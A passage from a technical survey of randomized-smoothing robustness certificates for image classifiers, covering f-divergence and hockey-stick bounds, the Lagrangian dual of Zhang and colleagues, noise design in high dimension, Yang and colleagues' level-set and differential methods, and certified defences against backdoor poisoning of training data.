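The loss comes from distributions that no shift can produce. The worst member of the KL set multiplies the density by 5 everywhere the rival wins and by 0.556 everywhere the winner wins, which brings the vote to 50–50. A shifted Gaussian can't do this, because its likelihood ratio rises smoothly in the direction of the shift. The ratio therefore varies within each region, which adds to the divergence without moving any votes. A real shift can't bring any classifier from 90% to 50% until its KL divergence reaches 0.821, but the worst member of the larger set does so at 0.511. At a distance of 0.505, where the KL certificate stops, the winning class still has at least 60.7% of the votes under any real attack.

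The same calculation handles a case that defeated the likelihood-ratio test, Laplace noise with an ℓ2 attacker. KL divergences add up over independent coordinates, and a Laplace coordinate shifted by u scale units contributes u + e^(−u) − 1, which is at most u²/2. The total is therefore at most ‖δ‖₂²/(2b²) for a shift in any direction, and

R = b√(−ln(4ρ(1 − ρ)))

is a valid ℓ2 radius. At ρ = 0.9 it is 1.01b. The evenly spread attack succeeds at about 1.28b, so the KL certificate gives up at most about a fifth of the best possible radius.

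### Hockey-stick divergences

One family of f-divergences loses nothing. The hockey-stick divergence of order t uses f(w) = max(w − t, 0) − max(1 − t, 0). For t ≥ 1 the second term vanishes, and the graph of f is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line, like a hockey stick. Order 1 is the total variation. Let H_t be the largest value of P′(A) − t·P(A) over all regions A, where P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the shift. For t ≥ 1 this equals the hockey-stick divergence. Any region with probability p before the shift then has at most

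t·p + H_t

afterwards. This is the differential-privacy inequality, with e^β = t and τ = H_t. Lecuyer and colleagues had used it with a loose estimate of H_t and with t no larger than e.

The bound is exact for a given shift. The region where the likelihood ratio is above t contains every point that adds to P′(A) − t·P(A) and no point that subtracts from it, so it attains H_t. When t gives this region probability 1 − ρ before the shift, its probability afterwards is exactly t(1 − ρ) + H_t. The classifier that returns the rival on this region therefore reaches the bound, and it is the worst-case classifier from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

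For Gaussian noise with t ≥ 1, H_t = Φ(r/2 − ln t/r) − tΦ(−r/2 − ln t/r). In the running example, a shift of 0.641 gives r = 1.28, the right order is t = 2.27, and H_t is 0.273. The rival's share after the shift is therefore at most 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.5, which is the tight limit. For the same shift, order 1 would give a bound of 0.578, which is too high for a certificate.

With two classes, a single order is enough once ρ is known. Bounding the runner-up separately requires a second. Because ρ varies between images, in practice one needs H_t for every order t. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that this full set gives the best certificate obtainable from the vote probabilities.

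The divergence has to suit the noise. For uniform noise, the KL divergence is infinite because the likelihood ratio is infinite on the part of the shifted cube outside the original, so KL gives no certificate. Total variation equals the fraction of the cube outside the overlap and gives the exact ℓ1 radius, b(2ρ − 1). For Laplace noise and the ℓ1 norm, KL gives a radius of 1.21b at ρ = 0.9, while the tight radius is 1.61b.

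### Votes or scores

All the radii so far use only the vote probabilities, which Dvijotham and colleagues call the information-limited setting. The inputs fall into three regions, according to whether the classifier votes for the winner, the runner-up or any other class. Replacing the likelihood ratio by its average within each region leaves the vote shares unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The search over all distributions therefore reduces to choosing the three vote shares after the attack that minimise the winner's lead, subject to the same bound η. There are only three variables, however large the image or the network.

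In the full-information setting, φ can be any bounded score, and the certificate uses the whole distribution of φ under the noise. A natural φ is the margin, the network's score for the winning class minus its score for the rival class. The smoothed classifier then averages scores, as Lecuyer and colleagues' classifier did.

Suppose a network has a margin of 0.9 on 90% of noisy copies and −0.1 on the other 10%, for an average of 0.8. From only that average and the range of possible margins, −1 to 1, the best Gaussian radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.641, the same as for a classifier that wins 90% of the votes. The full KL dual, which uses the whole distribution of margins, gives 0.94. The network's mistakes are mild, so an attacker has to move much more probability onto them to cancel the lead. KL is still a loose relaxation here, but the extra information more than makes up for it, because 0.641 is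 tight only for a certificate that uses just the average and the range.

The extra information is harder to estimate. Ordinary certification needs a confidence bound on one proportion, but the full-information dual needs a bound on the average of e^(−φ/λ). A few noisy copies with very negative margins can dominate that average. One has to fix λ and κ first and then test them on fresh samples. In the example, a Hoeffding bound (which assumes only that the quantity has a known range) with 100,000 draws and α = 0.001 allows for extreme margins that the sample may have missed. The best radius is then about 0.78, at λ = 0.4, which keeps only half of the gain over 0.641.

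The gains over existing certificates were slight for real networks. Dvijotham and colleagues reported improvements in either computation time or certified robustness on several image tasks and one audio task. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, which uses the distribution of the model's scores, also reports better guarantees than the naive method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If a two-class base classifier returns only hard votes, the distribution of φ contains nothing beyond ρ and the two settings coincide. Later certificates instead gained information by measuring the votes under a second noise distribution.

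### How much the relaxation loses

Yang and colleagues accepted the theory but objected that it was hard to apply in practice. The second step of the certificate is an easy low-dimensional problem, but the first requires working out by hand how far a perturbation can move each noise distribution, as measured by each divergence. This limits which noise the method can handle. They pointed out that the hockey-stick divergences, which would make the certificate tight, are hard to compute in general, and that Dvijotham and colleagues had used them only for Gaussian noise. For Laplace noise, Yang and colleagues' own baseline certificates were larger than those of Dvijotham and colleagues.

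The choice of divergence matters a good deal even for Gaussian noise. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, derived ℓ2 radii from several divergences by the argument of Li and colleagues. For two classes and σ = 0.5 they are as follows, after two corrections to his formulas:

| Divergence | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
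| Total variation | 0.126 | 0.524 | 0.659 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.101 | 0.472 | 0.715 |
| KL and χ² | 0.101 | 0.505 | 0.898 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.101 | 0.516 | 0.954 |
| Hockey-stick, all orders | 0.127 | 0.641 | 1.163 |

The total variation certificate is almost tight when the vote is close, as Hayes noted, but it falls further below the tight radius as ρ grows and never certifies more than 1.35σ. Two of the formulas Hayes printed need correcting. His KL formula is for Gaussian noise with variance σ²/2, so at standard deviation σ the radius is √2 times larger. With this correction, KL gives the same radius as χ² for two classes and a larger one than Hellinger, whereas he ranked it below both for nearly all values of ρ. His total variation radius is exactly twice the tight one for two classes, so it can't be a valid certificate. Replacing the gap between the top two classes with half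 of it gives R = 2σΦ⁻¹(ρ/2 + 1/4), which is the formula used in the table.

Hayes also tried to match the noise to the norm. He used generalised Gaussian noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|z/s|^p). It is Laplace noise at p = 1, Gaussian at p = 2 and close to uniform for large p. Against ℓp attackers he used the noise with exponent p, bounded its KL divergence and applied the KL certificate. With σ = 0.25 and 400 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, his ℓ2 certificates were about as good as those of Li and colleagues. His ℓ1 certificates were weaker than those of Lecuyer and colleagues, which were in turn weaker than the tight certificates of Li and colleagues. Part of the ℓ1 loss is avoidable, because he used the loose bound ‖δ‖₁/b on the KL divergence of Laplace noise. At ρ = 0.9 this bound certifies a radius of 0.51b, less than half of what the exact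 KL divergence gives.

For norms above ℓ2, the recipe does worse than Gaussian noise. Against an ℓ4 attacker on CIFAR-10, noise with p = 4, matched variance at σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 gives an ℓ4 radius of 0.058, while converting the tight Gaussian ℓ2 radius gives 0.086. The KL divergence of the p = 4 noise contains a term in ‖δ‖₂², which an attacker can make large by spreading a small ℓ4 budget over the image's 3,072 values. Hayes concluded that the certified radius vanishes as p increases.

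For a single image with one simple kind of noise, there is little reason to accept the f-divergence relaxation if the likelihood-ratio test is computable, unless the divergence happens to be exact or the scores carry much more information than votes. Later work by Yang and colleagues, and the dual in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, made the test computable for many more kinds of noise.

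### Poisoned training data

The relaxation is more useful when the randomness has several parts. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some training images so that the trained network misbehaves on test images that carry a chosen trigger. The defender can train thousands of networks, each on k images drawn with replacement from the n training images (called bagging) and then perturbed with noise. The networks vote on a test image, which may also have noise added.

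This mixture's likelihood ratio is intractable because the mixture has one component for each possible draw. There are n^k draws, a 478-digit number for 60,000 MNIST images and k = 100. But the divergence between the clean and altered mixtures is easy to bound. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* pairs each draw from the clean data with the same draw from the altered data. Because f-divergences are jointly convex, the divergence between the mixtures is at most the average divergence between the paired components.

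All draws that contain the same number j of altered images share the same bound, so only k + 1 terms remain. If the attacker alters a fraction a of the images, each by at most c in the ℓ2 norm, and the noise is Gaussian, then

H_t ≤ Σ over j of P(j) · H_t(r = c√j/σ),

where P(j) is the binomial probability of drawing j altered images in k draws. A trigger on the test image replaces c²j by c²j plus the square of the trigger's ℓ2 budget.

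With the paper's MNIST settings of k = 100 and σ = 0.5, suppose the attacker alters 1% of the images by at most 1 each in ℓ2 and leaves the labels and test image clean. A draw then has a 63% chance of containing at least one altered image. Without noise, we have to assume that any such image gives the attacker control of the network, so no majority is large enough for a certificate. With noise, the best order is about t = 2.5 and the sum is 0.405. The rival's share after the attack is then at most 2.5(1 − ρ) + 0.405, which is below 1/2 if ρ is above 0.962, so bagging and noise together can give a certificate.

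This certificate uses hockey-stick divergences of all orders, so the larger set does not by itself loosen it. The remaining slack comes from the averaging step and equals the increase in divergence when an observer also learns which images each draw contained. For bagging without noise, the slack is zero when all the records differ, because the draw can be identified from the training set. The framework also reproduces the certificates of BagFlip, an earlier defence that combines bagging with random flips of pixel values.

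The framework also weakens Yang and colleagues' objection that one can't use all hockey-stick divergences. It has closed forms for Gaussian, uniform and flipping noise and uses numerical integration for Laplace noise. It still requires hand derivations, though. Laplace noise against ℓ2 attackers needs special treatment, and the search for the worst shift under uniform noise relies on a loose bound.

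The new method improved greatly on RAB, an earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without bagging. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with a trigger on the test image, RAB's certified accuracy became trivial once the attacker altered more than 0.5% of the training images, while the new method's was still over 45% when the attacker altered 2%. RAB keeps every altered image in the training set, so its noise must grow with the square root of the number of altered images.

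The advantage over plain bagging was narrower. Bagging alone was always more accurate without an attack, because noise makes the training images harder to learn from. On MNIST, noise helped considerably when the attacker could change each image by 1 in ℓ2, but at 2 the certificate was almost the same as for arbitrary changes. Random label flips helped only on two-class tasks. Uniform noise was competitive only against ℓ1 attackers who altered less than about 1.2% of the images, and Laplace noise slightly outperformed Gaussian noise only against ℓ1 attackers at higher rates. The defender also has to train 1,000 networks for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST.

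## 2020: certification as an optimisation over all classifiers

The f-divergence certificate takes the classifier's votes as given and searches over distributions, including some that no attack can produce. In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues instead kept the exact shifted noise and searched over classifiers. This again gives the tight certificate, but in a form that a computer can evaluate for noise that has no closed formula.

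### The search

Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and read h(z) as the score it gives the winning class on the noisy copy x + z. Its average is E[h(z)] before the attack and E[h(z + δ)] afterwards. The only known fact about the real classifier is that its average before the attack is ρ, so the guaranteed vote is the solution of this problem:

minimise E[h(z + δ)] over all h with values in [0, 1] and all allowed δ, subject to E[h(z)] = ρ.

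Cohen and colleagues had posed the same problem for one shift at a time.

Zhang and colleagues point out that any set of functions containing the real classifier gives a valid bound, and that shrinking the set either raises the bound or leaves it unchanged. A set containing only the real classifier would give its exact robustness, but nobody can search over all δ for a neural network. Using the set of all functions with values in [0, 1] makes the problem solvable and requires no knowledge of the network.

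### The dual

The unknown h has a separate value at every point of the space. A Lagrange multiplier λ removes it in four steps:

1. Replace the constraint by E[h(z)] ≥ ρ, which leaves the minimum unchanged. Then add λ(ρ − E[h(z)]) to the objective, with λ ≥ 0. The added term is never positive for a function that meets the constraint, so the new minimum is a lower bound on the old one.
2. Write the averages as integrals. Copies of x + δ have density q(z − δ), so the objective becomes λρ − ∫ h(z)(λq(z) − q(z − δ)) dz.
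3. Choose h point by point. The worst h is 1 where λq(z) is larger than q(z − δ), and 0 elsewhere.
4. Substitute this h. What remains is λρ − D(λ, δ), where D(λ, δ) = ∫ (λq(z) − q(z − δ))₊ dz and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero.

Taking the worst shift and the best multiplier gives

vote after the attack ≥ max over λ ≥ 0 of [λρ − max over δ of D(λ, δ)].

D is the discrepancy between the two noise distributions. It lies between 0 and λ, and at λ = 1 it is the total variation distance. The function in step 3 is the worst-case classifier of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with λ as the threshold on the likelihood ratio. D also equals λ − 1 plus the hockey-stick divergence of order λ, so for a single shift this is the same exact bound as before. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats the problem as a fractional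 knapsack. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability before the attack and whose value is its probability afterwards, and the worst classifier is the selection with total weight ρ and the smallest total value.

The dual is exact for a single fixed δ, because the objective and the constraint are linear in h. With many possible shifts it can be loose, because it uses one λ for all of them, whereas an exact calculation could use a different λ for each. Zhang and colleagues proved that the dual is still exact if the same shift δ* is the worst one for every λ.

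Laplace noise with an ℓ2 attacker violates this condition. A shift that was worst for every λ would also be worst for every ρ, but here the worst direction depends on ρ. The dual is still a valid bound, but it may be too pessimistic.

### Recovering the Gaussian and Laplace radii

For Gaussian noise and a shift of ℓ2 length R, the worst h is the half-space δ·z ≤ R²/2 + σ² ln λ, and

D = λΦ(R/(2σ) + σ ln λ/R) − Φ(−R/(2σ) + σ ln λ/R).

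The derivative of D with respect to λ is the probability of the half-space before the shift, which is the first Φ term without its factor λ. The best λ therefore makes this probability equal to ρ. The two λρ terms then cancel, leaving Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − R/σ), the bound of Cohen and colleagues.

The table evaluates the bound for the running example (σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.9) and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

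| λ | λρ | D | Guaranteed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.383 | 0.517 |
| 2.18 | 1.966 | 1.355 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 2.700 | 2.110 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 4.500 | 4.046 | 0.454 |

The best multiplier, λ = 2.18, gives a lower bound of 0.611, which matches the direct formula, Φ(1.28 − 1). Every row is a valid lower bound, so a poorly chosen λ cannot produce a false certificate, though it can miss a valid one.

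For Laplace noise with scale b and an ℓ1 attacker, the worst shift changes a single value by R. The likelihood ratio then never exceeds e^(R/b). If λ is at least that large, λq(z) is at least q(z − δ) everywhere, so D is simply λ − 1 and the bound is 1 − λ(1 − ρ). The smallest such λ gives the best bound of this kind:

vote after the attack ≥ 1 − e^(R/b)(1 − ρ).

This is above 1/2 exactly when R is below −b ln(2(1 − ρ)), the radius Teng, Lee and Yuan had derived from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A smaller λ gives a better bound only when the guaranteed vote is already below 1/2, so it never changes the radius.

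One can check this by hand for Laplace noise. With variance matched at σ = 0.5, b is 0.354 and the radius at ρ = 0.9 is 0.354 × ln 5 = 0.569. At that distance λ = e^(R/b) = 5 and D = 4, so the guaranteed vote is λρ − D = 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. One classifier that attains this value returns the rival class whenever the noise on the attacked value exceeds 0.569. This happens with probability ½e^(−0.569/0.354) = 0.1, so the winning class gets 90% of the votes. After a shift of 0.569 the noise is centred on the threshold, and the rival gets half of the votes.

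### Accuracy and robustness

Zhang and colleagues read the dual as a sum of two terms. The first, λρ, depends on the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies. The second, −max D, depends only on the noise and the attacker, and measures how much the shifted noise overlaps with the original. Good noise should keep both terms large. The noisy copies should stay close enough to the clean image for the classifier to recognise them, and the noise should have enough spread or long enough tails that a shift changes its distribution little.

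The multiplier λ is the rate at which the guaranteed vote after the attack rises with ρ. In the table, λ = 2.18, so raising ρ by one percentage point raises the guaranteed vote by about 2.2 points.

### The thin shell

Gaussian noise does not stay near the clean image when the dimension is high. Suppose the noise density depends only on the distance from the centre, so that q(z) is proportional to φ(‖z‖). (In this section φ is a function of distance, not of the votes.) To find the density of the distance r itself, multiply φ(r) by the area of the sphere of radius r. In d dimensions that area grows as r^(d−1), so

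density of ‖z‖ at r ∝ r^(d−1) φ(r).

The same formula holds for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, whose balls also scale in proportion to r^d. For Gaussian noise, the density of the ℓ2 norm r is proportional to r^(d−1) exp(−r²/(2σ²)), which peaks at r = σ√(d−1). With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the peak is at 27.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so about 95% of noisy copies lie between 27.0 and 28.4 from the clean image. The Gaussian density is e^1152 times higher at half the peak distance, but the sphere there has e^2129 times less surface area, so practically no copies fall that close. The ℓ1 norm of Laplace noise with the same variance is similarly concentrated, at about 1,086 with a standard deviation of about 20.

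Zhang and colleagues concluded that Gaussian noise is suboptimal in high dimension, even against ℓ2 attackers. Its only adjustable parameter is σ, and reducing σ moves the shell inward but also makes it thinner, which they expected to cost robustness. Their remedy is to multiply the density by ‖z‖^(−k), which cancels part of the r^(d−1) factor. The density of the distance becomes

r^(d−1−k) exp(−r²/(2σ²)),

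the same as for a Gaussian in d − k dimensions. The exponent k must be smaller than d, or the density would have infinite mass near the centre. With k = 500 and σ = 0.5, the peak moves from 27.7 to 25.4 and the thickness stays at 0.35. Moving the shell to 25.4 with σ alone requires σ = 0.457, which reduces the thickness to 0.32.

The thickness of the shell does not determine the certificate, however. A base classifier can return the winning class exactly when the noise in the attacker's direction is below a threshold c. If the noise is symmetric, a shift of length c reduces the winning class's vote to 1/2. The certified radius is therefore at most c, where c is chosen so that the noise in that direction is below it with probability ρ. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise with k = 500 and σ = 0.5 is almost exactly normal in any one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.457. Its radius at ρ =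 0.9 is at most 0.586, the radius of ordinary Gaussian noise with σ = 0.457. Moving the shell inward by changing k therefore reduces the radius by at least as much as doing so by changing σ.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues increased σ to compensate for k, so that the noise had the same typical norm as the Gaussian noise used in training. For k = 500, this raises σ from 0.5 to 0.546. The shell is back at 27.7 but is 0.39 thick instead of 0.35, and the upper limit on the radius is again 0.641. The total variation distance between this noise and the original Gaussian is about 0.04, so no classifier's vote share can differ between them by more than about 4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues reported slightly higher certified accuracy than with Gaussian noise, but the shape of the noise can explain such a gain only through small increases in ρ.

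Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, also tested the thin-shell argument. They replaced the square in the Gaussian exponent with other powers η, giving a density proportional to exp(−½(‖z‖/s)^η), and matched the variance. In high dimension, the relation between ρ and the radius hardly depends on η and converges to σΦ⁻¹(ρ). Certified accuracies for η = 1, 2, 4 and 8 were within one percentage point of each other on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The results are so similar because all these noises lie close to one sphere, and a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly normal in any single direction. On CIFAR-10, they also tested the factor ‖z‖^(−k) with k so large that the norm varied like that of a 12-dimensional Gaussian, and it did no better than Gaussian noise.

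### Three noise designs

Zhang and colleagues proposed one family for each norm. With k = 0 they reduce to ordinary Laplace and Gaussian noise.

| Attacker | Noise density, up to a constant | Worst shift of size R |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ‖z‖₁^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₁/b) | one value changes by R |
| ℓ2 | ‖z‖₂^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)) | length R in any direction |
| ℓ∞ | ‖z‖∞^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)) | every value changes by R |

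The first two are usually called generalised Laplace and generalised Gaussian noise. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later paired this generalised Gaussian with a second sampling distribution to obtain more information about the classifier. Hayes used a different, coordinate-wise family that is also called generalised Gaussian.

The ℓ∞ case needs its own design because the ℓ2 family's certificate depends only on the ℓ2 length of the shift. Its ℓ∞ radius is therefore √d times smaller than its ℓ2 radius, as with Gaussian noise.

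The mixed design multiplies the Gaussian's exponential factor by a negative power of the largest coordinate. Among noise vectors of equal ℓ2 length, those with a smaller largest coordinate become more likely, and these point towards the corners of a cube. The worst ℓ∞ shifts also point towards the corners, and the design aims to increase the overlap between the shifted and unshifted noise.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a more obvious design, with the ℓ∞ norm in both factors, fails in high dimension. The problem is similar to that of uniform noise on a cube. Suppose the largest coordinate of the noise is typically 0.87, which corresponds to σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and the attacker changes every value by 1/255. In half of the noisy copies, the largest coordinate moves outward, and the density there falls by a factor of about a million. In most of the others, another coordinate of almost the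 same size moves outward instead. The original and shifted noise distributions barely overlap, so D is close to its maximum, λ, and only an almost unanimous vote could be certified.

They compared the three candidates for ℓ∞ on a toy classifier in five dimensions that returns the winning class inside a ball of radius 0.65. The mixed design gave the best trade-off between the accuracy and robustness terms, and the pure ℓ∞ design was worse than the ℓ2 family. Five dimensions are too few to conclude much about images. In 3,072 dimensions, the threshold classifier limits the mixed design as well, because the sum of the noise coordinates divided by √d is close to normal. At equal variance and equal ρ, the ℓ∞ radius therefore cannot be noticeably larger than the Gaussian one.

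### Finding the worst shift

The last column of the design table comes from two theorems, whose proofs rest on a mirror argument. Suppose the attacker increases δ₁, the shift of the first coordinate, which is already positive or zero. D changes only through the shifted density on the set S where λq(z) ≥ q(z − δ):

1. The shifted density rises at points with z₁ > δ₁, which the centre of the shifted noise is approaching, and falls at points with z₁ < δ₁.
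2. Reflect a point of S with z₁ > δ₁ in the plane z₁ = δ₁. The shifted density is the same at the mirror point.
3. The mirror point is at least as close to the clean image, so the unshifted density there is at least as high, and the mirror point also belongs to S.
4. Every rise inside S therefore has a matching fall inside S. The shifted noise loses probability on S, or at best keeps it, so D cannot decrease.

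Increasing the change to any coordinate therefore never weakens the attack, so an ℓ∞ attacker should change every coordinate by the full budget. Against the ℓ2 family, only the length of the shift matters, and the attacker should use the full budget. An ℓ1 attacker must also choose how to divide the budget among the coordinates, and a second reflection argument shows that putting it all on one is never worse. In each case, a single shift is worst for every λ, so the condition for a tight dual holds.

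### Estimating the discrepancy

For k above zero, D has no closed formula. Zhang and colleagues rewrote it as an average over unshifted noise,

D = E[(λ − q(z − δ*)/q(z))₊],

and estimated it by the mean D̂ of n draws. Each term lies between 0 and λ, because the likelihood ratio is never negative. A Hoeffding bound therefore applies, and with probability at least 1 − α the true D lies within

λ√(ln(2/α)/(2n))

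of D̂. The hockey-stick form, which averages (q(z − δ*)/q(z) − λ)₊, has the same expectation up to the constant λ − 1. Its terms can be arbitrarily large, so the same simple bound would not cover them.

The certificate must use the upper end of this interval. D enters the guaranteed vote with a minus sign, so an underestimate would overstate the vote after an attack and could certify an input that an attacker can flip. An overestimate only reduces the radius. For the same reason, ρ must be a lower bound. The failure probabilities of the two bounds add up.

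The exact answer is known for Gaussian noise, so that case can be used to measure how much this caution reduces the radius. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the margin is 0.0062λ. Subtracting it has the same effect as lowering ρ by 0.0062, which reduces the radius in the running example from 0.641 to 0.624. The reduction is much greater near ρ = 1, where the radius cannot exceed about 2.5σ, compared with 3.8σ when sampling error affects only the votes.

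Estimating D needs no passes through the network, though, so one can draw many more samples. With 100 million, the limit rises to about 3.5σ. D also does not depend on the image, so one estimate for a given λ and R serves the whole test set. For noise that depends only on the ℓ2 norm, Shu and colleagues reduced the calculation to one-dimensional integrals that can be evaluated numerically, without sampling.

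One also has to choose λ on separate draws, for the same reason as the winning class. The practical algorithm of Zhang and colleagues picks λ from a small first sample, then draws fresh noise to bound both ρ and D. It certifies the input at radius R if the resulting vote is at least 1/2. Each run tests one value of R, so finding the largest certified radius requires searching over R.

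## 2020: computing radii for many noise distributions

The dual of Zhang and colleagues tests one radius at a time, and for most noise it has to sample the discrepancy. Yang and colleagues wanted a formula or lookup table that turns ρ directly into a radius for whole families of noise. Their level-set method computes the exact effect of a shift, but only for very symmetric noise. Their differential method handles many more kinds of noise and usually gives a formula, though the formula may understate the radius.

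Both methods bound the growth function G(p, δ), the largest probability that a region of probability p can have after the noise shifts by δ. The classes other than the winner together hold a region of probability 1 − ρ, so the smoothed classifier's answer is safe if G(1 − ρ, δ) < 1/2 for every shift the attacker may use. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the region that grows most contains the points with the highest likelihood ratio. For a threshold κ > 0, this region is

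N = {z : κ·q(z − δ) ≥ q(z)},

the points with a likelihood ratio of at least 1/κ. If N has probability p before the shift, its probability afterwards is G(p, δ). The difficulty is measuring N when it isn't a half-space.

### Slicing the noise by density

The level-set method cuts the noise into thin layers of constant density. Let U_s be the superlevel set of all points where the noise density q is at least s. The density equals s on the boundary ∂U_s. For Gaussian noise these boundaries are spheres around the clean image, and for Laplace noise they are the surfaces of ℓ1 balls.

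The layer between heights s and s + ds has thickness ds/‖∇q(z)‖₂ at z, because the density rises from s to s + ds over a shorter distance where it is steeper. A patch of the layer therefore has probability equal to its area times s·ds/‖∇q(z)‖₂. Adding up the patches in a region gives the region's probability.

A point z on ∂U_s belongs to N if q(z − δ) ≥ s/κ, which means that z lies in the set U_{s/κ} after that set has moved by δ. N is therefore the union, over all heights s, of the pieces ∂U_s ∩ (U_{s/κ} + δ). Its probability before the shift is

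∫₀^∞ ∫ s/‖∇q(z)‖₂ dz ds, with z running over ∂U_s ∩ (U_{s/κ} + δ).

For the probability after the shift, measure positions from the new centre, w = z − δ. A point w on ∂U_s belongs to the region if q(w + δ) ≤ κs, so it has to lie outside the interior of U_{κs} − δ. The probability after the shift is

∫₀^∞ ∫ s/‖∇q(w)‖₂ dw ds, with w running over the part of ∂U_s outside U_{κs} − δ.

Each inner integral depends on how a level surface overlaps a displaced copy of another superlevel set. If the superlevel sets are balls, the level surface is a sphere, and the displaced ball cuts off a cap whose size has a standard formula. The share of a sphere of radius r that lies outside a ball of radius r′, with centres ‖δ‖ apart, is the Beta distribution function with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2, evaluated at ((r + ‖δ‖)² − r′²)/(4r‖δ‖). This leaves one integral over r for each probability, which a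 computer evaluates quickly even when d is in the thousands.

For Gaussian noise, the displaced balls cut every sphere along the same plane, z·δ = ‖δ‖²/2 − σ² ln κ, so the caps together form the familiar half-space.

### The lookup table

The calculation takes a shift and a threshold as inputs, whereas certification starts from ρ and needs a radius. Yang and colleagues therefore run it in reverse and store the results:

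1. Choose a list of increasing radii and a shift direction, such as the first coordinate axis.
2. For each radius, find by binary search the κ for which N has probability exactly 1/2 after the shift.
3. Compute the probability of N before the shift and record it. This is the largest share the other classes may hold if the radius is to be safe.
4. To certify an image, return the largest radius whose recorded share is at least 1 − ρ.

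For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, part of the table would look like this:

| Radius | κ | Largest share for other classes | ρ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.882 | 0.309 | 0.691 |
| 0.50 | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.067 | 0.933 |
| 1.00 | 0.135 | 0.023 | 0.977 |

An image with ρ = 0.9 gets a radius of 0.50 from this coarse table, and a finer grid would bring it close to the exact 0.641. The table depends on the noise and the dimension but not on the image or the network, so it can be reused for any model with the same noise and dimension.

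The method needs symmetry for two reasons. First, the level surfaces must intersect their displaced copies in pieces of known size, which is true of balls but not of most shapes in thousands of dimensions. Second, the calculation covers only one direction of attack, so if another direction is worse, the tabulated radius is too large to be a valid certificate. With ball-shaped superlevel sets and an ℓ2 attacker, all directions are equivalent, so calculating one is enough. Yang and colleagues note that cubes are also manageable, but they worked out the details only for balls.

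### The differential method

The second method asks how fast a region can gain probability at the very start of a shift. For a region of probability p, the growth rate γ(p) is the fastest possible gain over all such regions and all directions of unit norm:

γ(p) = sup over ‖v‖ = 1 and q(U) = p of lim_{r→0} (q(U − rv) − p)/r,

where q(U) is the probability of the region U under the noise. The unit of γ is probability per unit of distance in the attacker's norm. The radius follows in three steps:

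1. Move the input in a straight line from x to x + δ, and track the probability p of the region where the base classifier returns any class but the winner.
2. At every point on the line, this region grows no faster than γ(p). Raising its probability from p to p + dp therefore takes a distance of at least dp/γ(p).
3. The region starts at 1 − ρ and has to reach 1/2 before the answer can change. The attacker therefore has to cover a distance of at least

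R = ∫ from 1 − ρ to 1/2 of dp/γ(p).

This radius is valid for any base classifier, because no region can gain probability faster than the fastest-growing region of the same probability. It may not be tight, because the fastest-growing region can have a different shape at each value of p, whereas a classifier's region stays fixed as the input moves.

Finding γ is easier than finding the growth function. Write the density as q ∝ e^(−ψ). When the input starts to move in direction u, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at z rises at the rate u·∇ψ(z), called the slope at z. Among regions of probability p, the fastest-growing one consists of the points with the largest slopes, and its growth rate is the integral of the slope over the region, weighted by q. The largest such rate over all directions u is γ(p). Only the corners of the attacker's unit ball matter, because the rate at which a fixed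 region grows is linear in u. An ℓ1 ball has 2d corners, two on each axis, and they are all equivalent for the noise considered here.

For Gaussian noise, the slope is u·z/σ², which is normal with standard deviation 1/σ. Integrating it over the top fraction p gives the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. Substituting c = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) turns the integrand for R into the constant σ. Integrating from c = 0 to c = Φ⁻¹(ρ) then gives R = σΦ⁻¹(ρ), the tight radius of Cohen and colleagues.

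### A worked example with cubes

One example is the noise density q ∝ exp(−‖z‖∞/b) with an ℓ1 attacker. The density depends only on the largest absolute coordinate of z, so its superlevel sets are cubes. Here ψ = ‖z‖∞/b, and its gradient has length 1/b and points along the axis of that coordinate.

Let the attacker push along the first axis. The slope then takes only three values:

| Largest coordinate of the noise | Slope | Probability |
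|---|---|---|
| the first, with a positive sign | 1/b | 1/(2d) |
| any other | 0 | 1 − 1/d |
| the first, with a negative sign | −1/b | 1/(2d) |

A region of probability p between 1/(2d) and 1/2 grows fastest if it includes the whole first row and fills up with points from the second, which add nothing. Its growth rate is therefore γ(p) = 1/(2db), whatever p is. The integrand is the constant 2db, and

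R = 2db(ρ − 1/2), if ρ ≤ 1 − 1/(2d).

For larger ρ, the region is too small to cover the first row until p reaches 1/(2d), so γ(p) = p/b up to that point. Integrating both parts gives R = b(d − 1) + b ln(1/(2d(1 − ρ))). On CIFAR-10, the formula changes at ρ = 0.99984.

To compare this noise with others, match the variance. The noise has variance b²(d + 1)(d + 2)/3 per coordinate, so b = √3σ/√((d + 1)(d + 2)). Substituting this gives

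R = 2√3σ(ρ − 1/2) · d/√((d + 1)(d + 2)).

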